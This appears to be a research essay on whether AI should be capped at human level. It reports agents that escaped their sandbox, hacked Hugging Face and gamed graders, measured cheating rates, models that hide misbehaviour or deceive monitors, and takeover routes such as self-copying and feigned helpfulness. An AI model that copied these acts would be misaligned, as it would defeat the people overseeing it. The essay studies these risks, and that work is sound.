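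Bostrom doubts that AI just below AGI would save many lives quickly, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach billions of people. That is a good point, but it applies to superintelligence too, yet his model has death rates fall as soon as superintelligence succeeds. A superintelligence might save years by choosing treatments so well that few trials failed, but doctors would still need time to see whether patients were ageing more slowly.

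One commenter objected that Bostrom models safety research in detail but never estimates the chance that anti-ageing medicine arrives without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that such medicine would justify a longer wait, and that weaker AI might speed up its development. If AGI were available now with a 50% risk, and death rates had already fallen to the level he expects from superintelligence, the best pause would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3. For someone who discounts the future by 1.5% a year instead of 3%, it would be about 15 years. The pause stays finite because he also assumes that superintelligence would make life twice as good.

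Nobody knows exactly what human-level AI could achieve, but some benefits need much less than superintelligence:

| Benefit | What it plausibly needs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Better diagnosis and prediction of protein shapes | Narrow superhuman tools | Such tools already exist |
| Cheap tutoring, legal help and software | Many human-level workers | People can do this work, but there are too few of them |
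| Cures for most individual diseases | Many human-level researchers, with narrow tools and faster trials | Human scientists have cured diseases before |
| Reversing ageing | Unknown | It may take more research of the ordinary kind, or insights beyond human scientists |
| Copying human minds into computers within decades | Probably superhuman general ability | Scientists still understand the brain poorly |
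| Defence against a hostile superintelligence | Superhuman general ability | Weaker systems would probably lose |
| Agreements on war or climate change | Possibly none of these | Governments' interests conflict |

Aguirre's claim that tools are enough seems reasonable for most of what would help people over the next couple of decades, if the tools can include large numbers of human-level AI workers. Amodei's hopes for medicine depend on a "country of geniuses in a data center", which means many experts rather than one mind more capable than all of them. Aguirre would still forbid such a system if the geniuses worked autonomously, so his limit would mean forgoing more benefits than a ban on superintelligence alone.

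The most important uncertainty is whether reversing ageing takes superintelligence, because Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years depends on ageing being reversed. If it does, a permanent ceiling would deprive most people alive today of the chance of a vastly longer life. If human-level researchers could reverse ageing in thirty years instead of ten, a great many people would still die because of the ceiling, but the survivors could wait until superintelligence was safe to build.

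### Doubts about superintelligence itself

Some critics think superintelligence is too remote or vague to argue about. O'Sullivan (2025) argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that the belief that it is inevitable comes from technology "prophets" who also want people to believe that only they can make it safe.

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft book chapter from 2025, argues that intelligence may not be a single scale with people partway up and superintelligence at the top, because bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees are intelligent in different ways. It adds that nobody knows how to build a system that surpasses people in every way, and that a more limited one might lack the abilities that matter. It also argues that problems such as climate change persist largely because many people would have to act against their short-term interests, which a cleverer plan may not change.

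The events of 2026 have weakened the case that superintelligence is remote. The chapter argues that there is no good reason to assume that fluency in language can turn into scientific creativity. Williams recounts that a mathematician has since used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Even the industry expected slower progress. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) forecast "very small discoveries" for 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. Helping to prove one theorem does not make a model superintelligent, and Epoch AI's tests show how far the same generation of models falls short at other work. But the weaknesses of the models of 2025 are not a good enough reason to think superintelligence is too distant to plan for.

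Current models are better at some tasks than others, which supports the point that intelligence has many dimensions. Nothing AI did in 2026 answers the point about conflicting interests either, because a proof that a computer can check won't make a government cut its emissions.

The vagueness of the word "superintelligence" is more of a problem for laws than for warnings. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the sceptic Fearon, who asks how anyone can define something that, by hypothesis, people can't yet conceive of. It replies that people found viruses hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger. That is enough to justify concern, but a court needs a definition. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that the Sanders and Casar bill would ban traits that, by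 its sponsors' own account, AI already in use has.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised companies' claims about language models, opposes a permanent ban on superintelligence. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, however, Marcus (2026) is open to a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, until people have much better ideas about regulation and alignment. The draft chapter argues that some risk is acceptable for human-level AI, which could take over dangerous and tedious work, but that serious risks are not acceptable for superintelligence because its benefits are so speculative. On that view, people could reasonably want human-level AI and nothing beyond it even if they weren't especially afraid of losing control.

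## Whether superintelligence is a different kind of danger

People who want AI to stop at human level usually believe that superintelligence would be a different kind of danger, not just a greater one. Many technologies become more dangerous as they improve, and engineers respond by strengthening the precautions they already use, such as fitting better brakes to a faster train. A danger is different in kind if no amount of strengthening would make those precautions work. If superintelligence is dangerous in that way, a limit below it makes sense even for someone who accepts considerable risk from human-level AI. If the danger differs only in degree, human level is no more natural a place to stop than any other.

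The case that superintelligence is a different kind of danger rests on four arguments: people could no longer judge its work, it could defeat everyone who opposed it, a failure would leave nobody able to try again, and safeguards that worked on weaker systems might not work on it.

### Work that nobody can judge

People often supervise work they couldn't do themselves. An employer who can't program can pay a second programmer to check the first one's code. This works because somebody understands the code, and given enough time, somebody could also understand the work of a human-level AI. A superintelligence might produce plans that the best experts couldn't evaluate even after years of study. Developers also train models by rewarding work that people consider good, so once people's judgement fails, training could reward answers that are convincing but wrong.

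Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's safety plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They expect supervision to get gradually harder as the gap in ability between the system and its human supervisors widens, especially when the system works at machine speed and scale. For very capable systems, they would have other AI help the human supervisors with the checking.

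In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly supervision fails. They had language models of different abilities play four games in which one side tries to deceive or escape and the other tries to stop it. In Mafia, villagers look for a secret killer among them. In Debate, a judge picks an answer after two models have argued for opposite ones. In Backdoor Code, a model inspects a program for a hidden flaw. In Wargames, a monitor tries to prevent a fictional AI from escaping.

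They rated the models on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A player who is d points behind wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400)),

so someone 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven. To rate general ability, they used a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They then estimated how often supervision would succeed against a model 400 points more capable than the overseer. The answer was 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. In Debate it was 51.7%, but a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which each trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next.

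The figures come from fitted curves, and the models misbehaved only because a prompt told them to. They are still evidence against plans to supervise a superintelligence through a chain of weaker models. Success falls steadily as the gap in ability widens, with no break at human level. But the curves assume steady change between plateaus, so they could hardly have shown a sudden break.

In every game except Backdoor Code, overseers gained more from extra ability than the models they were watching did. That suggests the danger depends less on how capable AI is than on how far ahead it is of whoever checks it. People can't raise their own ability much, so they will fall behind. AI overseers could keep up, but people would need good reason to trust them.

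People may also be able to supervise an AI without following everything it does. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that when engineers can't judge every change an AI makes to a program, they should judge the decisions and requirements that the changes have to satisfy. These are short and stable, and there are far fewer of them than there are changes. This would probably work for a payroll system, because its owners know what they want it to do. It would work less well if nobody could write down what counts as a safe result, or if only the AI could predict what a decision would lead to.

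Supervision can also fail when the work is fully understandable. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a project needs and the oversight it gets. Such a gap can appear at any level of AI ability, because closing it takes time and money that companies may not want to spend. Superintelligence could add a gap that companies could not close with any amount of money or attention.

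### Defeating everyone at once

Even the most powerful people in history have faced opponents about as clever as they were. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) explains why a superintelligence might have no such opponents. By Bostrom's definition, it would surpass people in planning, persuasion and nearly everything else that matters in a conflict. To gather resources and avoid being shut down, it could make money on financial markets, sway public opinion, break into computer networks and keep copies of itself in many places. It would also anticipate attempts to stop it. If all this is right, people would lose even if every government worked together.

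The argument moves rather quickly from AI that is more capable than any one person to AI that is more capable than all people combined. Bostrom's definition guarantees only the first, so the argument is much stronger under Aguirre's stricter definition, which requires both.

Intelligence also isn't the same as power. People control the power stations, factories and armies, and a system that plans better than any general still needs something to command. How much it could achieve through persuasion and hacking alone is one of the least certain parts of the debate. Its opponents would probably have capable AI too. If several superintelligences with different aims were about equally strong, none could easily overpower the rest, though people might not do well if those systems fought or struck a bargain with each other.

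AI wouldn't need a single superior mind to defeat everyone who would resist it, since a million copies of a human-level system might defeat opponents that one copy couldn't. The argument that superintelligence is a different kind of danger identifies a real threshold, the point at which AI could win that conflict, but there is no reason to think that point is at human level.

### No second attempt

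Engineers have made most technology safe by learning from failure. After a plane crash, investigators find the cause and manufacturers fix it. This works only if people are still able to fix things afterwards. A superintelligence that had escaped control and could defeat all opposition would have every reason to stop them. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that humanity "likely gets only one chance" to respond correctly, and Engels and colleagues also think there may be only one chance with the first superhuman systems.

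This inherits the weaknesses of the argument about overpowering everyone, because a failure is final only if nobody can reverse it. And "one chance" is in some ways too optimistic, since each new and more capable system is another occasion on which control could fail. Engels and colleagues work out how long control would last. If every occasion carries the same chance p of a permanent loss, the number of occasions after which control is as likely lost as kept is

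ln(½) ÷ ln(1 − p).

If each new generation of AI carried a 10% risk of people losing control, their chance of still being in control would fall to 50% after about 6.6 generations. At a 1% risk, it would take about 69. With a new generation every six months, that is a little over three years at the higher risk and about 34 years at the lower. These aren't forecasts, because the risk might fall as developers learned more, or one well-behaved superintelligence might prevent later failures. But they show that people could survive the first superintelligence and still lose control to a later one.

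Human-level AI could also cause irreversible disasters, for example by helping somebody kill people with an engineered plague. But survivors of a plague can rebuild and take precautions against the next one. Survivors of an attack by a hostile superintelligence would still have it working against them. That is a much better reason to treat superintelligence as a separate kind of danger than the number of people it might kill.

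### Safeguards that don't carry over

Shah and colleagues plan for AI that matches or exceeds the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leave the novel risks of superintelligence for later work. They assume that capability won't jump suddenly if the inputs to AI research grow gradually. If they are right, developers can test their safeguards on each generation of AI and find faulty assumptions before these do much harm. The safeguards then only need to work for the next few steps in capability, rather than for an arbitrarily capable system.

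Even if an AI's abilities grow smoothly, its situation may change abruptly. Suppose a model has goals that its developers wouldn't approve of, and is capable enough to understand that it would be caught if it acted on them. It therefore behaves well and passes every test. At some point a successor becomes able to act on such goals and get away with it. Developers see no difference between the two models, because both behaved well for as long as misbehaviour was pointless. Developers can't test what a system does with a real opportunity to take over without giving it one, and if they stage a fake opportunity, a capable model may recognise that it is fake.

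Methodologically, this seems to be the hardest of the four problems, because more tests of the same sort wouldn't solve it. It arises only if training has produced a model with hidden goals, which may be rare. Researchers might also learn to detect such goals from a model's internal workings instead of its behaviour.

#### How far alignment training generalises

The best recent evidence concerns a simpler problem, whether training a model to behave well in one kind of situation improves its behaviour in another. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's older models in three fictional scenarios that tempted them to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Before further training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

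They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, but the rate only fell to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this training brought it down to about 1%. They then tried quite different examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice, and these worked as well with a twenty-eighth of the data.

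Training directly on situations like the tests did not improve the model's results in separate audits. This method is risky because it hides misbehavior from the tests without removing the cause. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

So alignment can carry over to unfamiliar situations, particularly when a model learns the reasons for good behaviour, but a model can score well on tests without having learned them. The experiments also compare situations rather than levels of ability. Nobody has yet shown that training that works on one model will work on a successor far more capable than people, and showing this would require building the successor.

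#### Whether more capable models behave worse

So far, misbehaviour doesn't simply rise with ability. If it did, that would directly justify a ceiling. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tests cover 25 scenarios and repeat each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary to reach a goal.

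| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models in the world, cheated least, and the seven models with the lowest cheating rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic. How a company trains its models evidently has a large effect on how often they cheat.

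*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), also found no clear trend. In AISI's own tests of hacking ability, every model checked tried to cheat some of the time, and more capable models did not cheat more often. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

A low cheating rate is only partly reassuring. If a company ran a million tasks a day and its agents cheated in 0.8% of them, that would be 8,000 cases a day, although real tasks may offer fewer temptations than Gray Swan's. AISI also points out that the consequences could get worse even if the rate stayed the same, because a more capable model may cheat in ways that are more damaging and harder to detect. The measured rate would also be low for a model that was very good at hiding its cheating.

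### Dangers that don't need superintelligence

The opposing view is that danger rises continuously, and that much of it arrives before AI surpasses people. Shah and colleagues note that automating what people can already do, and running it at much greater speed and scale, could achieve things qualitatively beyond what humans accomplish. A hundred thousand AI hackers, each no cleverer than a person but working without sleep and sharing every discovery, could threaten a bank in ways that one hacker could not.

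Misuse requires even less capability. Swoboda and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers took a narrow program built to design medicines and used it to look for harmful compounds instead. It proposed thousands of possible chemical weapons. A general system with expert knowledge could help many more people attempt such things, even if it were perfectly obedient.

AI could also help a small group seize power. Anyone who wants to overthrow a government, or stay in office illegally, normally needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove much of the protection that their possible refusal provides. It would only have to be about as competent as the people it replaced, and alignment wouldn't help if the AI was loyal to the plotters. Aguirre also warns in *Keep the Future Human* that governments could use AGI to watch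 and manipulate entire populations.

People might also give control away. Aguirre imagines a chief executive whose competitors use AI advisers that make better and faster decisions, so the executive has to use one too. Its advice keeps proving good, and eventually the executive's job is to approve whatever it recommends. Much the same happens to military commanders and officials. People end up deciding little and forget how to run things without help, even though no AI has fought them or disobeyed. Switching the systems off would then be about as impractical as abolishing the internet.

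People could gradually lose control by delegating to human-level AI, since a machine only has to be cheaper and somewhat better than the person it replaces. More capable AI would speed this up because those who refused to delegate would be at a greater disadvantage. This is also the hardest of these dangers to fit into an argument about a threshold, because there may be no identifiable point at which control is lost.

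Aguirre argues that a country which saw a rival approaching a decisive lead in AI would be strongly tempted to attack first. Because it would be reacting to what it expected the rival to build, war could break out before superintelligence exists, or even if superintelligence turned out to be impossible. A ceiling on AI capability would remove some of the motive to attack if both sides trusted it, but might increase the danger if neither did.

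Some critics argue that if people's recklessness, greed and lack of foresight cause the danger at every stage, there is little need to work on superintelligence in particular. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. They agree that tackling those failings would prevent many disasters, but doubt that it would be enough. Several research groups could each behave responsibly and still produce something dangerous together. If this also counts as human frailty, the claim becomes true of any technology and would not help anyone decide what to do. People may also be unable to overcome their failings well enough to manage something more capable than they are.

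### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The most informative case so far happened in July 2026 and involved systems well short of superintelligence. OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents responsible for the incident were running a research model that the company never meant to release. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

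Instead they found ways to communicate, got online and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They later gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network. No person had told them to attack anyone. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

The agents launched the attack merely to do well in their tests, some of which may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating, but they believed a correct answer wasn't enough to satisfy the grader. They were wrong, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

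Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know the attack was happening. One of its teams had noticed agents communicating and going online in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't realize how significant this was. An alarm on 19 July finally led to an investigation. OpenAI says the monitoring it already used elsewhere, which wasn't running on these tests, would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in.

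The incident complicates the claim that superintelligence is a different kind of danger. The agents escaped their restrictions, attacked outsiders and pooled their efforts, all of which people tend to associate with much more capable AI. Together they achieved more than any one of them probably could have. Supervision failed for an ordinary reason, which was that the company didn't use the precautions it had. The failure had little to do with the work being too advanced to understand, since investigators could follow what the agents had been doing once they looked.

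But people did get a second attempt. OpenAI stopped the tests, locked the main model away and changed its safeguards. The agents were pursuing test scores rather than their own survival, which presumably made them easier to stop. They also got in one another's way, and some refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical. A more capable group with the same faults might have been better organised and much harder to find. Amodei, who fears this, says milder incidents have already happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

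Other evidence suggests that this wasn't a freak event. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a May 2026 report in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, documented 44 incidents of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. Some of the agents tried to hide what they had done. METR used information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Axios reports that researchers who studied the July attack don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

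### The risks one by one

Sorting the risks by the level of AI they require shows how much would remain under a ceiling.

| Risk | With human-level AI | With greater ability | Does it need superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons or cyberattacks | Already a problem | Worse attacks become possible, but so do better defences | No |
| Agents that cheat or break out | Already a problem | Not necessarily more frequent, but more harmful and harder to detect | No |
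| Seizure of power by a small group | Possible once AI can replace the people whose help the group needs | Easier for whoever is furthest ahead | No |
| War over AI | Possible if rivals fear what comes next | More likely as a decisive lead gets closer | No, the prospect of it is enough |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Possible wherever AI is cheaper and better than people | Faster and harder to reverse | No |
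| Work that no expert can check | Limited to a few areas | Common | Mostly |
| Takeover against united opposition | Conceivable with enormous numbers of copies | Increasingly plausible | Probably |

Most of these dangers exist at or below human level, so stopping AI there wouldn't make the world safe. It would keep several of them from getting worse and mostly prevent the last two. Whether that is worth forgoing superintelligence depends largely on how likely one thinks an AI takeover is, since that risk depends most on going beyond human level.

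### Checkpoints

A common reply to fears about superintelligence is that people would have plenty of opportunities to prevent a disaster. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent all-powerful computer is "don't build one". As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from several critics, a superintelligence could threaten humanity only if people built it, gave up control over the resources it runs on, automated the whole economy, gave it access to terrible weapons and failed to switch it off. People could stop at any of these steps.

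Swoboda and colleagues don't think the later checkpoints would help much. A superintelligence could acquire resources through markets or manipulation and hack its way to weapons nobody had chosen to give it. By the time people decided to switch it off, it might have copied itself elsewhere, or become so important to power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause chaos.

They are perhaps too quick to dismiss a superintelligence's dependence on people. It couldn't build power stations or chip factories by hacking, and if it killed everyone while it still needed human workers, it would soon stop running. One critic they discuss compares this dependence to people's need for the plants that produce oxygen. The constraint is real, but it mostly affects timing. Companies want to automate factories and power stations anyway, because it saves money. A patient superintelligence could be helpful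 until they had finished, and nobody would see the last step as a decision about humanity's fate.

The early checkpoint is much more promising, and Swoboda and colleagues agree. People can still decide not to build a superintelligence. But they would have to recognise that they are about to build one, and then stop everyone who might do so. Abilities can appear in a new model without warning, experts disagree about what they mean, and competition gives companies a reason to play down the danger. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined it. Companies have since shown more willingness to slow down, but only after an incident that was hard to ignore.

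That incident is also a small test of the checkpoint argument. OpenAI had the technical ability to intervene in late May and again in early July, but it missed both chances because the people who saw the warning signs were not the people who had to act on them. When the alarm sounded on 19 July, the company intervened successfully. So a checkpoint works if somebody is watching, understands what they see and can still act. At human level the first two conditions often fail, but with superintelligence the third might fail too, and better management couldn't restore it.

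### What remains of the claim

AI can be dangerous before it reaches human level, so the strong version of the claim, that AI is safe up to that point and a new kind of danger beyond it, is wrong. Agents that fall short of skilled people at much of their work have already escaped their restrictions and attacked other companies. Misuse, seizures of power and the gradual surrender of control don't require AI that is smarter than a person. None of the evidence shows a sudden change at human level either. Supervision gets worse as the gap in ability between an AI and its supervisor grows, and how much models cheat depends heavily on how developers train them.

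The claim that superintelligence is a different kind of danger holds up much better in a narrower form. People can recover from most failures of human-level AI if they notice them and work together, but a sufficiently capable system could make recovery impossible even if everyone noticed and cooperated. That is a difference in kind, although the danger may rise smoothly until that point.

Where this point lies depends on how capable AI systems are in combination, how many are running, what they have access to and how good the defences are, including defences that use AI, so it isn't necessarily at human level. A vast number of poorly supervised human-level agents might pass it, while a superhuman program for diagnosing illness might never come near it. Nobody knows where it is, and the only conclusive test would be to cross it, so there is a good case for stopping well short. Human level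 is a reasonable place for that margin to begin, mainly because people have some experience of supervising minds about as capable as their own.

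## Whether human-level AI leads on to superintelligence

Human level works as a safety margin only if AI stays there. AI seems unlikely to stay there on its own, so people would have to hold it there, and limiting each model's ability might not be enough. Models that are individually no better than people could still reach superintelligence by working in very large groups or by designing their successors.

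### No natural stopping point

Google DeepMind's safety plan assumes that there is "no human ceiling". Shah and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle in current methods that would limit AI to human ability, and they give three reasons. AI already outperforms the best people at several well-defined tasks, so superhuman ability is possible. AI systems are becoming more general, so superhuman ability should spread to more tasks. And nobody has found a principled reason why AI should stop improving once it matches the most capable people.

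The first claim has become stronger since 2025, now that a model has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. The last claim is only that there is no argument for a limit near human level, and there is at least one candidate. Language models learn mostly from human writing, so one might expect them to level off at about the ability of the best human writers. Reinforcement learning weakens this argument because it rewards whatever succeeds, including methods no person has thought of. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go entirely by playing against itself, and became far better than any human.

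But AlphaZero played games whose rules determine who won. When only human judgement can tell good work from bad, training may push a model towards what people already think is good. If a natural ceiling exists, it is probably in this kind of work, such as planning research or choosing which problem is worth solving. That would fit Epoch AI's finding that the leading models recycle existing ideas. Such a ceiling wouldn't prevent AI from becoming superhuman at mathematics, programming or hacking.

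Genewein and colleagues also think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of AIs. A human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, but a data centre doesn't. They expect diminishing returns or physical limits to determine where progress ends. Some of those limits are strict. Even a superintelligence would have to wait for experiments on living things or economies if it couldn't simulate them accurately, and building anything takes time and energy. But there is no reason for any of these limits to coincide with human ability.

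There is no obvious reason for AI progress to stop at human level, but it won't continue unless somebody pays for the chips, trains the next model or sets the existing ones to work. A ceiling would have to block every way people could push AI past human level.

### More compute and new methods

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence: more compute, new methods, large groups of agents and recursive self-improvement. Developers can pursue all of them at once, and progress on one tends to speed up the others.

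The simplest route to superintelligence is to keep training larger models on more data. For years, performance has improved fairly predictably with scale, but nobody knows how much ability the next increase will add. Suppose the compute available for AI, adjusted for better methods, grows tenfold a year. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much compute as the last, AI gains one step a year, but if ability grows in proportion to compute, it becomes ten times greater every year. The evidence from the past decade doesn't show which of these is closer to the truth beyond human level.

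Developers may also run short of good training text later this decade. Models can get worse when they train on their own output, but a human-level model might produce better material, for example by practising in detailed simulations. A ceiling could block this route more easily than the others, because very large training runs need very large data centres.

New methods are much less predictable. Current models are still weak at continuous learning, very long tasks and robust planning, and a discovery that fixed one of these weaknesses could suddenly make them more capable without any more chips. But most past gains in efficiency have come from many small changes. This makes a ceiling harder to enforce, because there may be no single breakthrough for a government to forbid.

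### A million worker-years a year

The route through groups needs no improvement in any individual model. Suppose a company runs 100,000 copies of a human-level model, each thinking ten times as fast as a person. In one year they do

100,000 × 10 = 1,000,000

worker-years of thinking. This assumes that the copies keep office hours. If they worked around the clock, the total would be more than four million.

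DeepMind's standard for superintelligence is a system that, in perhaps one year, beats what tens of thousands of experts could do in ten. Fifty thousand experts would put in 500,000 worker-years in that time. The 100,000 copies would match this in six months, half the time the standard allows, so a group of human-level models would already count as a superintelligence if measured by hours of work.

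The quality of the work matters as well as the hours. AGI as DeepMind defines it only has to match the median person, and a million years of work by median people wouldn't replace half a million years by experts. Speed also matters, separately from the number of copies. In one year, a copy running at ten times human speed can follow a single line of thought for the equivalent of ten years. A million copies at human speed would do as much total work as 100,000 at ten times that speed, but none of them could get more than one year into a problem whose steps have to be done in order.

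#### What a group can do

A group like this could try thousands of approaches at once, cover every specialism and check each result many times. It could also avoid much of what slows down large human organisations, because copies can share almost everything they learn and don't need years of training. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a small experiment from April 2026, in which nine Claude agents worked on an open-ended AI safety problem by proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings on a common forum. They closed 97% of the performance gap they were working on, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week.

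The comparison makes the agents look somewhat better than they are. They worked for more than 800 hours in total, while two people would work perhaps 80 in a week. The problem also had a score that showed which ideas were working. But the agents' time cost about $18,000, or roughly $22 an hour, and a company that wanted ten times as much could buy it.

#### What one superhuman mind could add

A group can't use an idea that none of its members is able to have. A thousand patient clerks using Roman numerals can multiply very large numbers, but someone who thinks of writing numbers in columns of units, tens and hundreds makes most of the clerks unnecessary. A mind well above human level might find ideas of this kind where human-level minds would only put in more work. It could also consider a whole problem at once, whereas a group has to divide the problem up and may miss a connection between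 two parts.

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-rated chess player, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote. Kasparov won, but it took 62 moves and four months. The crowd did well largely because many of them followed the analysis of a few strong young players. Even organised this way, the crowd's numbers didn't quite make up for the difference in ability.

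For some purposes, the difference between a group of human-level AIs and a single superhuman mind hardly matters. A million worker-years would be enough to search most of the world's important software for security flaws, or to argue individually with every voter in a country. That much work would also be very difficult for humans to supervise. If a person could review a year of an AI's work in about six weeks, the company would need more than 100,000 full-time reviewers. They could understand any particular piece of work, which might not be possible with a superintelligence, but nobody could understand all of it.

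A cap on each model would do nothing about this, but a cap on each running system would help. By Aguirre's figures for the speed and computing needs of the original GPT-4, the million worker-years would take about 40 times the computing he allows a single system. But the owner could divide the copies among 40 systems, each within the limit, and let them exchange messages. To prevent that, regulators would have to count as one system everything that works towards the same goal.

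### When AI research feeds on itself

Recursive self-improvement is the hardest route to superintelligence to block at human level, because a human-level model can by definition do much of the AI research involved. Shah and colleagues consider it plausible that automated research would produce more and better automated researchers, which would do still more research, so that progress keeps accelerating. Whether it keeps accelerating or slows down depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

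Economists have a simple way to model whether human-level AI leads on to superintelligence. They define software efficiency as the amount of AI work a given set of chips can do, and r as the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. If r is 2, doubling that total lets the same chips do four times as much AI work.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Each time efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling also takes more research than the last one did, by a factor of 2^(1/r). The time it takes therefore changes by a factor of

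2^(1/r) ÷ 2.

If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is greater than 1, each doubling is quicker than the last. If r is less than 1, the extra researchers can't keep up with the growing difficulty, and progress slows even though no human is holding it back.

Small differences in r matter a great deal. These are the results if the first doubling takes three months and r never changes:

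| r | Time for the second doubling | Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8.5 months | About 4,500 years |
| 0.8 | 3.6 months | About 6 years |
| 1 | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 2.7 months | 19 months |
| 1.4 | 2.5 months | 14 months |
| 3.6 | 1.8 months | 8 months |

Published estimates of r cover this whole range. Researchers at Epoch AI estimate r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for image recognition. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses 1.2 as a central estimate for AI research, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Davidson and Houlden thought there was about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

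None of this evidence is very good. Chess programs and image classifiers aren't much like language models, and it is hard to measure how much research people have done in a field. Also, r can't stay above 1 forever, since chips must have limits. Genewein and colleagues expect growth to follow an S-shaped curve that eventually flattens, but say that nobody knows where. A thousandfold gain before then could be more than enough to take human-level AI past any ceiling.

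### Experiments and chips

The main objection to the feedback model is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. If the number of chips stays fixed, a hundred times as many AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting for results.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple version of this in which labour and computing for experiments matter equally. The rate of discovery is then proportional to the square root of each, so a hundred times as much labour produces only ten times as many discoveries. In the feedback model, r would then have to exceed 2 rather than 1 for progress to speed up. The estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, which comes from years when researchers were gaining both chips and colleagues, would no longer be enough.

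Better methods reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. But this only helps if small experiments are informative. If researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, and the best ones keep getting larger, the number of useful experiments may not grow at all.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate whether research labour can replace computing power, using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Two versions of their model produced opposite results. In one, labour could readily replace computing power. In the other, which accounted for the expense of frontier experiments, the two were complements, so adding researchers without adding chips would soon help very little.

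*When AI Builds AI*, a report from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes a July 2025 workshop where experts were just as divided. Some observers in the report expected full automation and rapid acceleration, while others saw AI as an ordinary extension of the software researchers already use. Since then, AI has begun to do a large part of researchers' work, so there is now some direct evidence.

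### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic let METR, the nonprofit that evaluates AI models, into the company to find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of the increase came from AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and took no payment. It interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

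On 5 November METR announced that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate depends heavily on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores.

| Measurement | Speed compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on the company's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
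| The same data, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from other developers included | 1.4 times |
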